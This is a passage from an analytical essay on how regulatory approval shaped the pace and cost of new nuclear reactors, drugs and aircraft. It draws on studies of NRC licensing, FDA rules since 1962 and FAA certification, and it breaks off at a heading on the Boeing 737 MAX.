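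Part 52 also lets the NRC certify a standard design for 15 years and approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. When a utility later applies to build a certified design, opponents cannot reopen questions that the certification settled. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when it was certified or if public safety requires the change.

Certification also restricts the builder. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that reinforcing steel for the foundation of a new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia did not match the certified design. The owners had to get a license amendment before they could pour the concrete in March 2013. Under the older procedure, a company could start with a less complete design and settle the details as it built, but had less protection if the NRC later changed its mind.

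### Orders, cancellations and construction times

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978. The table gives the yearly figures, though historical lists differ by a reactor or two.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
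| 1979–1983 | 0 | 54 |

The boom in reactor orders had been over for four years when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Costs were already rising in the late 1960s, when the regulator was still the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found costs rose 15–20% in the year to March 1968, due partly to wages, materials and interest and partly to stricter readings of the safety rules.

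The two new reactors at Vogtle went from application to operation under the NRC, although critics often claim that it has never licensed a plant from start to finish. The claim was true in one sense until 2023, because no reactor whose owner first applied after the NRC opened in January 1975 had gone into operation. But the NRC had issued both the construction permits and the operating licenses for some plants whose owners had applied to its predecessor. Palo Verde in Arizona, for example, got its construction permits in 1976 and began commercial operation in 1986.

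Vogtle is still not a good example of the licensing process. Its owners applied for a combined license in 2008, received it in 2012 and began commercial operation of the two reactors in 2023 and 2024. Licensing took almost four of the fifteen years before the first reactor began commercial operation. Construction took eleven years instead of the planned four or five, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The owners of V.C. Summer, a South Carolina project with the same design, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

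*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that crews at Vogtle and Summer installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. Licensing also contributed to Vogtle's delays. Forsyth and colleagues report that by 2012, the plant's owners and contractors were already in an $800 million dispute over delays in getting key regulatory approvals.

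The strongest evidence that permits were not the main obstacle in this period is that companies left licensed plants unbuilt. By January 2017 the NRC listed combined licenses for six projects, but only two, Summer and Vogtle, had begun construction. The companies behind the other four (Fermi, Levy, South Texas and Lee) had permission to build but did not, at a time when natural gas was cheap. The NRC's safety requirements may have helped make those plants too expensive, but a faster review would not have fixed that.

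### How much of the cost came from regulation?

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear power tends to get more expensive wherever it is built, or mainly did so in the United States. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They compared overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. For American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the overnight cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. It rose much further for reactors still under construction at the time of the accident, the most expensive of which cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

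Most of the other countries had milder increases, and in South Korea costs fell steadily. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear group where two of the three researchers worked, concludes that nuclear technology does not inherently get more expensive. It also describes an exception among the American plants, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident but took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Its builders faced the same regulator as those of the other American plants, so regulation cannot explain all of the differences in cost and construction time.

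Koomey and colleagues objected that overnight costs exclude interest, which is a large part of what utilities pay. They also argued that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and that the South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. They wrote that, without South Korea, the data show costs rising almost everywhere from the 1970s onward. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues found in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that more than 97% of 180 reactors went over budget. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for coal, gas and similar plants and 8% for wind farms.

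The critics are right about interest. Leaving it out hides one of the main costs of delay, which matters a great deal when judging a regulator. Their doubts about South Korea are also reasonable. But neither objection explains the surge in American costs after 1979, and Koomey and colleagues accept that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs, partly through stricter regulation.

France is the more useful comparison. It typically built its standard 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, according to Pielke, and costs rose only modestly within the series. France and South Korea both licensed their reactors, so licensing does not necessarily lead to the delays and rising costs seen in the United States. But each country also had a single utility that built similar plants repeatedly, while the United States had dozens of utilities choosing among competing designs. That variety also slowed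 licensing, because regulators had to review a growing number of different plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of American rules from that of the industry's organization.

Eash-Gates and colleagues looked inside the American costs. They first estimated a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total installed capacity doubles. If cost C depends on cumulative capacity x as

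C ∝ x^(−b), then the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

Planners usually assume that the costs of nuclear power fall by 1–10% with each doubling of capacity. Across 107 American plants, costs rose by 115% with each doubling. Standard designs did not help, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four most common designs.

They then broke down the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987, even though the reactor design stayed the same. A government database that they cite lists the causes as new safety rules, builders' nervous reactions to those rules, rework, excessive precision and low morale. Regulation contributed to most of these, but so did bad planning.

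The researchers modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost growth between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff, including NRC inspectors, interfering with construction work. This share probably understates regulation's full effect, because safety rules also influenced redesigns and worker morale, which the researchers counted separately. The 30% also shouldn't be applied to a whole plant, since the direct costs in the model covered only 3–4% of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987. After 1987, the largest single cause of the building's cost growth was a thicker steel shell, which Westinghouse adopted as part of a simpler cooling system.

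Forsyth and colleagues tried to estimate how much each party added to the cost and construction time of a whole plant. They compared a well-run American project from 1987, which took 72 months, with a typical one, which took 98 months and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. In their model, the regulator caused 22.2% of the extra cost and 13.0% of the extra time, designers and managers caused 40.6% of the extra cost, and late deliveries by equipment suppliers caused the most delay.

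These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. For example, the researchers assume that the regulator caused all the rework due to incomplete designs, which seems unfair to the regulator. But both of the projects they compare were built under the rules of the 1980s, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of every plant. The study is good evidence that management made a large difference among plants under the same regulator, but it cannot show what a plant would have cost under the rules of 1967.

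### Demand, interest rates and the end of orders

Utilities in the early 1970s expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. In 1972 they overestimated the generating capacity they would build by 25% for the late 1970s and by 60% for the early 1980s. By the summer of 1982 the country had about 75 gigawatts less capacity than utilities had forecast five years earlier, a gap roughly equal to 75 large reactors. Utilities also canceled coal plants, but far fewer than nuclear plants, so weak demand was not the only problem with nuclear power.

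High interest rates made delays much more expensive. If a builder spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, the final cost is the overnight cost multiplied by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion ends up costing $1.20 billion if construction takes six years and the interest rate is 6%. Doubling either the construction time or the interest rate raises the total to $1.46 billion, and doubling both raises it to $2.24 billion. A delay caused by the NRC therefore added much more to a plant's cost in 1981, when interest rates were exceptionally high, than it would have in 1967. Any precise division of the added cost between regulatory delay and interest rates is somewhat arbitrary.

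Utilities also delayed some plants deliberately. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* describes them slowing construction in the mid-1970s because they were running out of money. Waiting made sense because they no longer needed the power so soon.

Demand and finance explain the collapse in orders better than licensing does. Regulators had been tightening the rules for years, so tighter rules alone seem unlikely to have cut orders from 28 to 4 in one year. Rising costs, due partly to regulation, had also made nuclear power less attractive by then. Regulation explains more about what happened to the reactors that utilities had already ordered. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and those plants bore the worst of the delays and cost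 increases.

### NuScale's two reviews

NuScale was the first company to get NRC certification for a small modular reactor, a design small enough that much of it can be built in a factory. It applied at the end of 2016. NRC staff accepted the application in March 2017 and finished their safety evaluation 41 months later, in August 2020. The NRC then had to issue the approval as a formal rule, which it published in January 2023. The whole process took about six years, including more than two after the staff had finished the technical review.

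NuScale said preparing the application cost more than $500 million. That total includes engineering that any company would need before it could sell a reactor, although people often cite all of it as the cost of regulation. Some of the work was needed only because of the NRC, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

By the time the rule came out, NuScale wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version of the certified 50-megawatt reactor, and the new version needed its own approval. The second review went much faster. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023, and its staff approved the design, called US460, 22 months later, on May 29, 2025. The reviewers already knew the basic design, and this kind of approval does not require a formal rule. But it gives a buyer less protection against later challenges than a certification would.

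Neither approval led to a built plant. NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and neighboring states, canceled its project in November 2023 after the expected price of the power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The six-year review slowed NuScale and may have lost it customers while interest rates were low. But the Utah project's power would still have been expensive if the license had been free and immediate.

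### The attempt to speed up

Congress and President Trump have both pushed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to write efficiency into its mission, cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors, and set a 25-month limit for some combined licenses at existing nuclear sites. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to rewrite its rules accordingly.

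The recent approvals have come close to that limit. The table gives two durations because the NRC counts from the start of its formal review, while a company's wait begins when it applies.

| Approval | Date | Months from filing | Months of formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale US460 design | May 2025 | 29 | 22 |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower), construction permit | March 2026 | 23 | 22 |
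| Clinch River, Tennessee (TVA), construction permit | September 2026 | 16 | 14 |
| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy), construction permit | November 2026 | 19 | 18 |

The improvement is real, but a comparison with Vogtle's four years would exaggerate it, because Vogtle's combined license also covered operation, while all three new plants still need an operating license. Clinch River also had a head start, because its owner already had a permit for the site and the reactor draws on an earlier design that had been through licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The executive order doesn't explain all of the improvement either. X-energy's chief executive attributed the early permit for Long Mott partly to reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark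 construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

The NRC has also added a third procedure, Part 53, for reactors of any type. The NRC developed Parts 50 and 52 around water-cooled plants, so developers of other designs often had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 relies more on analyzing each design's risks. It is still largely untried. TerraPower expects to be the first company to use it, for Kemmerer's operating license, and the NRC is still writing the guidance on what applicants should submit. The NRC agreed to waive its fees for that review because it expected to learn from the review (*Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request*, December 2, 2026).

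Other changes reduce how much the NRC must examine. A rule it completed in October lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors the Energy Department or the military has already authorized. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new kinds of reactor and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The broader rewrite the NRC proposed this summer is not yet final. It is 553 pages long, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

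It is too early to say whether the faster reviews are as careful as the old ones. Using existing test data should save time with little loss of safety, provided the reactors really are similar. Giving the independent committee less to review is riskier, because it removes a check by people outside the agency just as the staff face a deadline. The commissioners may also feel pressure to meet that deadline now that the president has fired one of their colleagues.

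The companies with new permits are not rushing to build. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned utility developing the Clinch River project, has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who will share the cost. Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott, and may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027. If it goes ahead, the plant should start up early in the next decade. Dow's 19-month wait for its construction permit would then be roughly a quarter of the time between its application and its first electricity.

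## What did FDA approval do to the pace of new drugs?

FDA approval made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop, and companies introduced far fewer of them after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Most of the delay comes from producing evidence for the agency, which takes roughly ten times as long as the agency's own review. Approval also affects which drugs companies study. But regulation explains only part of the industry's long decline in productivity, and doctors might trust new drugs much less without FDA approval.

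### A gate before research and a gate before sale

At the first gate, a company files an investigational new drug application and waits 30 days before testing the drug in people. The application contains the results of animal tests and a plan for the human trials. Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage in a small group. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. At the second gate, after the trials, the company submits a new drug application for permission to sell the drug.

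The first gate governs research. A company can invent a molecule and study it in cells and animals without the FDA's approval, but it cannot test the drug in people. Nuclear licensing has a similar gate before construction, but a utility applying for a construction permit usually knows what it wants to build, while a drug company is asking to run an experiment.

The FDA can still stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold. In phase 1, the grounds mostly concern danger to the participants, unqualified investigators, or too little information to judge the risks. In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too weak to meet its stated objectives, even if the drug seems safe. When the agency suspends a trial, the company cannot enroll anyone new and normally has to take existing patients off the drug. The FDA has 30 days to review the company's response to a hold. Unlike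 a new trial, which can begin if the FDA does nothing, a suspended trial cannot restart until the agency gives notice.

The agency also influences trials informally. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), its comments on a company's plans are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them. But a company that ignores them takes a big risk, because the same agency will later decide whether it can sell the drug.

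### The 1962 amendments

From 1938, companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The amendments required evidence that a drug works, ended automatic approval, and gave the FDA control over human trials. Because Congress introduced control over human trials and tightened the requirements for selling a drug at the same time, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

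The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) counted new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had marketed before) and other new products, such as combinations of existing drugs.

| Average per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

Peltzman used the growth in demand for drugs before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced afterward without the amendments. He attributed the whole gap between this prediction and the actual number to the new law. He then weighed the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market against the loss of effective ones. The Becker Friedman Institute credits this method with pioneering cost-benefit analysis of the amendments. Peltzman estimated that at most about 10% of the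 drugs introduced before the law had been ineffective, so the law seemed to have blocked far more effective drugs than ineffective ones.

The main weakness of this study is that the gap also includes the effects of anything else that reduced innovation after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes. The rapid discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easiest opportunities, and better toxicology may have led companies to do more tests whatever the law required. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous drugs under study would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

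Peltzman's estimate of how many drugs were ineffective is also open to doubt. The 1962 law made the FDA review drugs already on the market, and by 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. The FDA's list included many combination drugs, while Peltzman's estimate covered only new chemical entities, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the FDA's findings suggest that the efficacy rule removed more ineffective drugs than he allowed for.

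The FDA defended its record by arguing that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, found this hard to support, partly because the agency could not settle on a list of important drugs. In four assessments between 1971 and 1974, it counted 21, 8, 9 and 4 among the drugs introduced in 1959. Sales figures also count against the FDA's argument. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 captured 20% of the prescription market, compared with 5.5% for those introduced from 1967 to 1971.

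### The comparison with Britain

Britain offered a way to estimate what would have happened without the amendments. In 1963 it began reviewing drugs for safety before sale, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that reached the two countries between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States.

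Wardell also concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. British patients suffered more side effects from new drugs, but he judged this harm small compared with the damage older drugs already caused. However, his comparison starts in 1962, just after thalidomide had left the British market. Britain had let the drug be sold, while the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market using the agency's older safety powers. Including thalidomide would greatly strengthen the case for a safety review but add little to the case for requiring proof of efficacy.

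Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. They measured the number of new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending, assuming that drugs followed spending by five years.

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–1966 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
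| 1966–1970 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–1974 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If British productivity fell for reasons that also applied in America, the remaining difference is a factor of about two. The researchers then fitted a model to American data from 1954 to 1974:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

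Here N is the number of new drugs, E is earlier research spending, and D is 0 before the amendments and 1 afterward. T₁ and T₂ measure time before and after 1960, and the 0.15 comes from the British decline. In this model, the amendments multiplied the cost of each new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Another version measured strictness by the FDA's approval time, which rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, and gave a factor of about 1.9. Across all the versions, the estimated factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.3.

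The study was designed to err on the low side. Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat, and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States, so regulation probably caused part of the British decline too. But the British data cover only two years before 1962, a short baseline for an industry that introduced few drugs a year. A rough doubling of costs is more believable than Peltzman's view that the law caused the entire decline.

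Britain also stayed ahead after both countries required proof of efficacy. *The drug lag* (1989) found that from 1977 to 1987, Britain introduced 114 drugs first and the United States 41. This may be partly because of how the agencies worked. In Britain, outside experts whose careers did not depend on the outcome advised ministers on each drug, while the FDA left decisions to full-time officials. Grabowski pointed out that an official faces serious consequences for approving a dangerous drug, but patients harmed by a delay rarely know that it harmed them.

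### What user fees changed

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. These are now usually ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, plus 60 days at the start for most new chemical entities. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and they attributed about two-thirds of the improvement to the law.

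It is harder to establish whether faster reviews made drugs more dangerous. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from all drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. Philipson and Sun also found that the benefits exceeded the costs in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (2007).

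The estimate of harm relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most people don't report side effects. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, these reports suggested about 1,350 deaths. But David Graham, an FDA safety researcher, and colleagues (2005) used the medical records of Californian patients to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks across the country, of which roughly 44% were fatal. Even the lower figure implies about 39,000 deaths. At 16 years of life lost per death, Vioxx alone would account for more than 600,000 lost years, about twice the law's highest estimated benefit.

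This shows that the harm from a single widely used drug can outweigh years of benefits from faster decisions, but it does not prove that the user-fee law did more harm than good. A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues (2012) also found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, which suggests that the deadlines sometimes made reviewers rush.

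### Review is a small part of the time and cost

The FDA now takes about a year to review a typical new drug under the standard timetable, while developing one takes 10 to 15 years in all, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Abolishing the review but still requiring the same trials would therefore save a company perhaps a year.

Costs follow the same pattern. The FDA charges more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, a small fraction of the cost of developing a drug. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites two estimates of that cost. Wouters and colleagues found a median of $985 million and a mean of about $1.3 billion, using public data on 63 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. DiMasi and colleagues arrived at about $2.8 billion, using confidential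 data on 106 products from large companies. Both estimates include the cost of failed drugs and of tying up capital for years, which is harder for small companies to do.

About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 wins approval, and roughly three-quarters of development spending goes to drugs that fail. The FDA is responsible for only part of this spending. A careful company would test a drug in people even if no law required it, and many drugs fail because they don't work. Regulation adds the cost of the trials a company would not otherwise have run, and nobody can directly observe how much that is.

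### The long decline in research productivity

Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) named the industry's long decline Eroom's Law, which is Moore's Law (the rapid improvement of computer chips) spelled backward. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010:

P(t) = P(1950) × 2^(−(t − 1950)/9)

Over 60 years that comes to almost seven halvings, or a roughly hundredfold fall. For decades, research spending grew enormously while the FDA approved about 20 to 30 drugs a year, so the number of new drugs did not itself fall a hundredfold.

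The British comparison suggests that the 1962 amendments multiplied costs by 1.8 to 2.3, enough to explain about one of the nearly seven halvings in productivity. Later rules probably added to the decline, since Scannell and colleagues also blamed regulators for tightening standards after each scandal and seldom loosening them. But productivity was already falling in the 1950s, before the FDA required proof of efficacy, so the amendments cannot have started the decline.

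Scannell argues in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the most important cause of the decline is probably the growing stock of good, cheap drugs. A drug's price often falls by about 90% when its patent expires, though it works as well as before. More than 90% of American prescriptions are now for generics. A new blood pressure drug has to compete with excellent old ones, so companies turn to diseases that researchers understand poorly, such as Alzheimer's. This cause overlaps with regulation, because a company may need a larger trial to show that its drug improves on a good existing treatment.

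The second cause is poor laboratory models. *When Quality Beats Quantity* calculates that a small improvement in how well an animal or cell test predicts results in people can matter more than testing ten times as many molecules. The best models, such as those for bacterial infections, have already led to successful drugs, so companies have little reason to keep using them. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010, partly because genetics has given researchers better models of some rare diseases. Productivity can evidently recover somewhat while the FDA keeps both gates.

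### How long trials change what companies study

Regulation can also change which drugs companies research. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin. Suppose one drug treats advanced cancer and needs a three-year trial to show that patients live longer, while another prevents cancer and needs a 15-year trial. If both companies file their patents two years before the trials start and wait a year for approval, the first has 14 years of protected sales and the second has only two. The second company may never start, even if its drug would save more lives.

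*Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined four decades of cancer trials and found that private research leaned heavily toward patients with short life expectancies, whose trials finish sooner. Publicly funded research leaned that way less (Medical Xpress, 2015), so scientific difficulty alone cannot explain the pattern. The American Economic Association's *Long clinical trials may skew the research agenda for drug companies* gives short-term thinking by companies and the limited length of patents as possible causes.

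The best evidence that the length of trials matters comes from blood cancers. For these, the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a change in blood counts, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Budish and colleagues found no similar shift of research away from longer-lived patients in these cancers. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the distortion. This figure depends on how many useful drugs the missing research would have produced, but the evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing.

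Accepting surrogate endpoints shortens trials but weakens the evidence. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it cleared a protein from the brain, although the evidence that it slowed the disease was disputed. Its maker abandoned the drug three years later. Longer patents or public money for long trials would correct the bias against drugs that need such trials without lowering the standard of proof, but patients or taxpayers would have to pay.

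### Carpenter's case for approval

Carpenter, who has since studied approval regulation for AI with Carson Ezell, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) and other work that the FDA helps create the market it regulates. Doctors and patients cannot judge a new drug by looking at it, and its maker has a reason to exaggerate. If nobody trustworthy checks the maker's claims, doctors may avoid new drugs or refuse to pay much for them. Companies with good drugs would then earn less and have less reason to run expensive trials. The FDA's credible power to reject drugs solves this problem, because a company that wins approval has shown that its drug meets a standard weaker rivals could not meet.

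On this view, counting the drugs that regulation prevented misses those that companies developed only because approval made people willing to buy them. The approval requirement also produces knowledge, since few companies would otherwise pay for a large trial that might show their product to be useless.

The years after 1962 offer only weak support for Carpenter's argument. If proof of efficacy had made doctors much more confident, each new drug should have won a larger share of prescriptions. Peltzman found that the average share stayed at about a tenth of 1%. But doctors already had some assurance from the safety reviews that began in 1938, and trust may take longer than a decade to build. The argument better supports having some credible approval process than any particular level of strictness. It also depends on the agency's reputation, which a few bad approvals could damage.

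### COVID-19 vaccines and emergency authorization

The FDA may authorize an unapproved product during a declared emergency if it "may be effective" and its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. This is a lower standard than the substantial evidence of effectiveness that full approval requires. For the COVID-19 vaccines, the agency still expected large phase 3 trials but asked for a median of two months of safety data after the final dose, much less than for full approval.

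Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine on about 44,000 people. They applied on November 20, 2020, and the FDA authorized it for emergency use on December 11, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Full approval came in August 2021, so emergency authorization brought the vaccine to the public about eight months sooner, during the deadliest winter of the pandemic. *Peltzman Revisited* calls the net benefits of accelerated approval unprecedented.

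The three-week review took about 6% of those eleven months, close to the share of development time that review takes for an ordinary drug. The evidence also came in much faster, for reasons that had little to do with the legal standard. Scientists had worked on similar vaccines for years, and companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another. The government committed billions of dollars to doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Infection was so common that within four months the main trial had recorded the 170 cases used in its final analysis. None of this would speed up a trial for a slow disease like Alzheimer's.

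The looser standard also had drawbacks. In March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospitalized COVID-19 patients, with very little evidence that it helped them. The agency revoked the authorization in June after better trials found no benefit. The vaccines succeeded under an emergency standard partly because the FDA insisted on much stronger evidence than the law required.

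### The faster reviews of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aims to cut a review from ten or twelve months to one or two. Companies submit much of their material early, and senior reviewers from different offices meet to judge the application. The agency chooses products that serve national priorities, including lower prices and domestic manufacturing, so the commissioner has considerable discretion over who gets a fast decision.

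The program's first approval came in December 2025, after about two months, for a version of the antibiotic Augmentin to be made in the United States. Augmentin had been in use for decades, so its approval is weak evidence of how well the program can handle a new drug. Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron, which the FDA approved in April 2026, was a better test. Lilly had acquired the rights to the drug in 2018, so finishing the review most of a year early shortened its development by only about a tenth. Any safety problems that the faster review missed may take years to appear, as they did with Vioxx.

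A change in February 2026 could save companies more time, because it affects the evidence they must produce. The FDA's leaders said that one convincing trial plus supporting evidence would replace two trials as the default basis for approval. Many cancer and rare-disease drugs had already been approved this way. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of appearing to work in a single trial, but only one in 1,600 in two independent trials. The supporting evidence is supposed to make up for the missing trial, and how well it does so will depend on how strictly reviewers judge it.

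## What did FAA certification do to the pace of new aircraft and drones?

Certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) slowed some kinds of aircraft far more than others. Before 2019, the FAA usually approved Boeing's new jets within two years of their first flight, and certification affected their designs more than their timing. Approvals took much longer after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Drones and air taxis had a different problem, because for years the FAA had no rules that fit them.

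### From a design to an aircraft in service

The FAA approves a design with a type certificate, a factory with a production certificate and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. The type certificate takes the longest. While waiting for it, a company can build and fly prototypes under an experimental certificate, so it can do most of its research before the FAA approves anything for sale.

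The FAA and the manufacturer first settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, and for an airliner they stay fixed for five years. A manufacturer that takes longer may have to meet newer rules. Nuclear builders had less protection in the 1970s, when the regulator changed the requirements for half-built plants. Once the list is settled, the manufacturer uses calculations and tests to show that it complies with each rule, and near the end FAA pilots fly the aircraft.

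For airliners, the rules require any failure that could destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. With 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, the expected number of such failures is

5,000 × 3,000 × 10^−9 = 0.015 a year,

or one every 67 years. Failures that the manufacturer classes as less serious can be more frequent and get less analysis, so a great deal depends on the classification.

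When existing rules do not cover a feature of a design, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries overheated within ten days, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for about three months. Special conditions let a new technology proceed without a new general rule, but their effectiveness depends on how well engineers understand the technology.

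The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every calculation, so it lets manufacturers' own staff make many of the findings on its behalf. Boeing has run a unit for this since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. This delegation saves months of waiting and uses the people who know the design best, but it also creates a conflict of interest because Boeing pays their salaries.

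### How the rules shape designs

Manufacturers design aircraft to stay within regulatory thresholds. For decades, airplanes weighing more than 12,500 pounds faced stricter rules, and Beechcraft gave its King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop, a maximum takeoff weight of exactly 12,500 pounds. The Chinese company DJI sells a 249-gram drone, one gram below the weight at which American hobbyists must register.

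The rules can also accommodate an unusual design. Small single-engine airplanes had to be able to recover from a spin. Cirrus instead fitted its SR20 with a parachute for the whole airplane and persuaded the FAA to accept this as equally safe. The FAA certified the SR20 in 1998.

Certification affects aircraft design most through its treatment of older designs. A company that modifies a certified design can apply for an amended type certificate. The parts it changes significantly must generally meet current rules, but other parts can stay under older rules, and the FAA can make an exception where compliance would cost too much for the safety it would add. This makes modest improvements cheap and gives companies a reason to keep updating a design long after they would otherwise have replaced it.

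### The Boeing 737 MAX

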